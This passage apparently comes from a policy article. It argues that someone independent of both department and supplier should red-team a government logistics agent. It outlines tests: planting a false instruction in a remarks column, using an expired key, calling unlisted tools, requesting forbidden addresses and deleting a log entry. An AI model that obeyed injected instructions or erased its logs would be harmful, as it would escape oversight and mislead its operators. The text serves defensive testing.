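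None of these rules yet requires someone independent of both the department and the supplier to attack a working agent and report how often the attack succeeds. GAO is independent, but its October audit covered staffing, meetings and unfinished plans. A basic test of the logistics agent might take an afternoon. A tester would put a false instruction in the remarks column, try an expired key, call a tool that isn't on the list, request a forbidden web address and try to delete a log entry. The tester would then repeat the false-instruction attack a few hundred times, because a model's behaviour varies.
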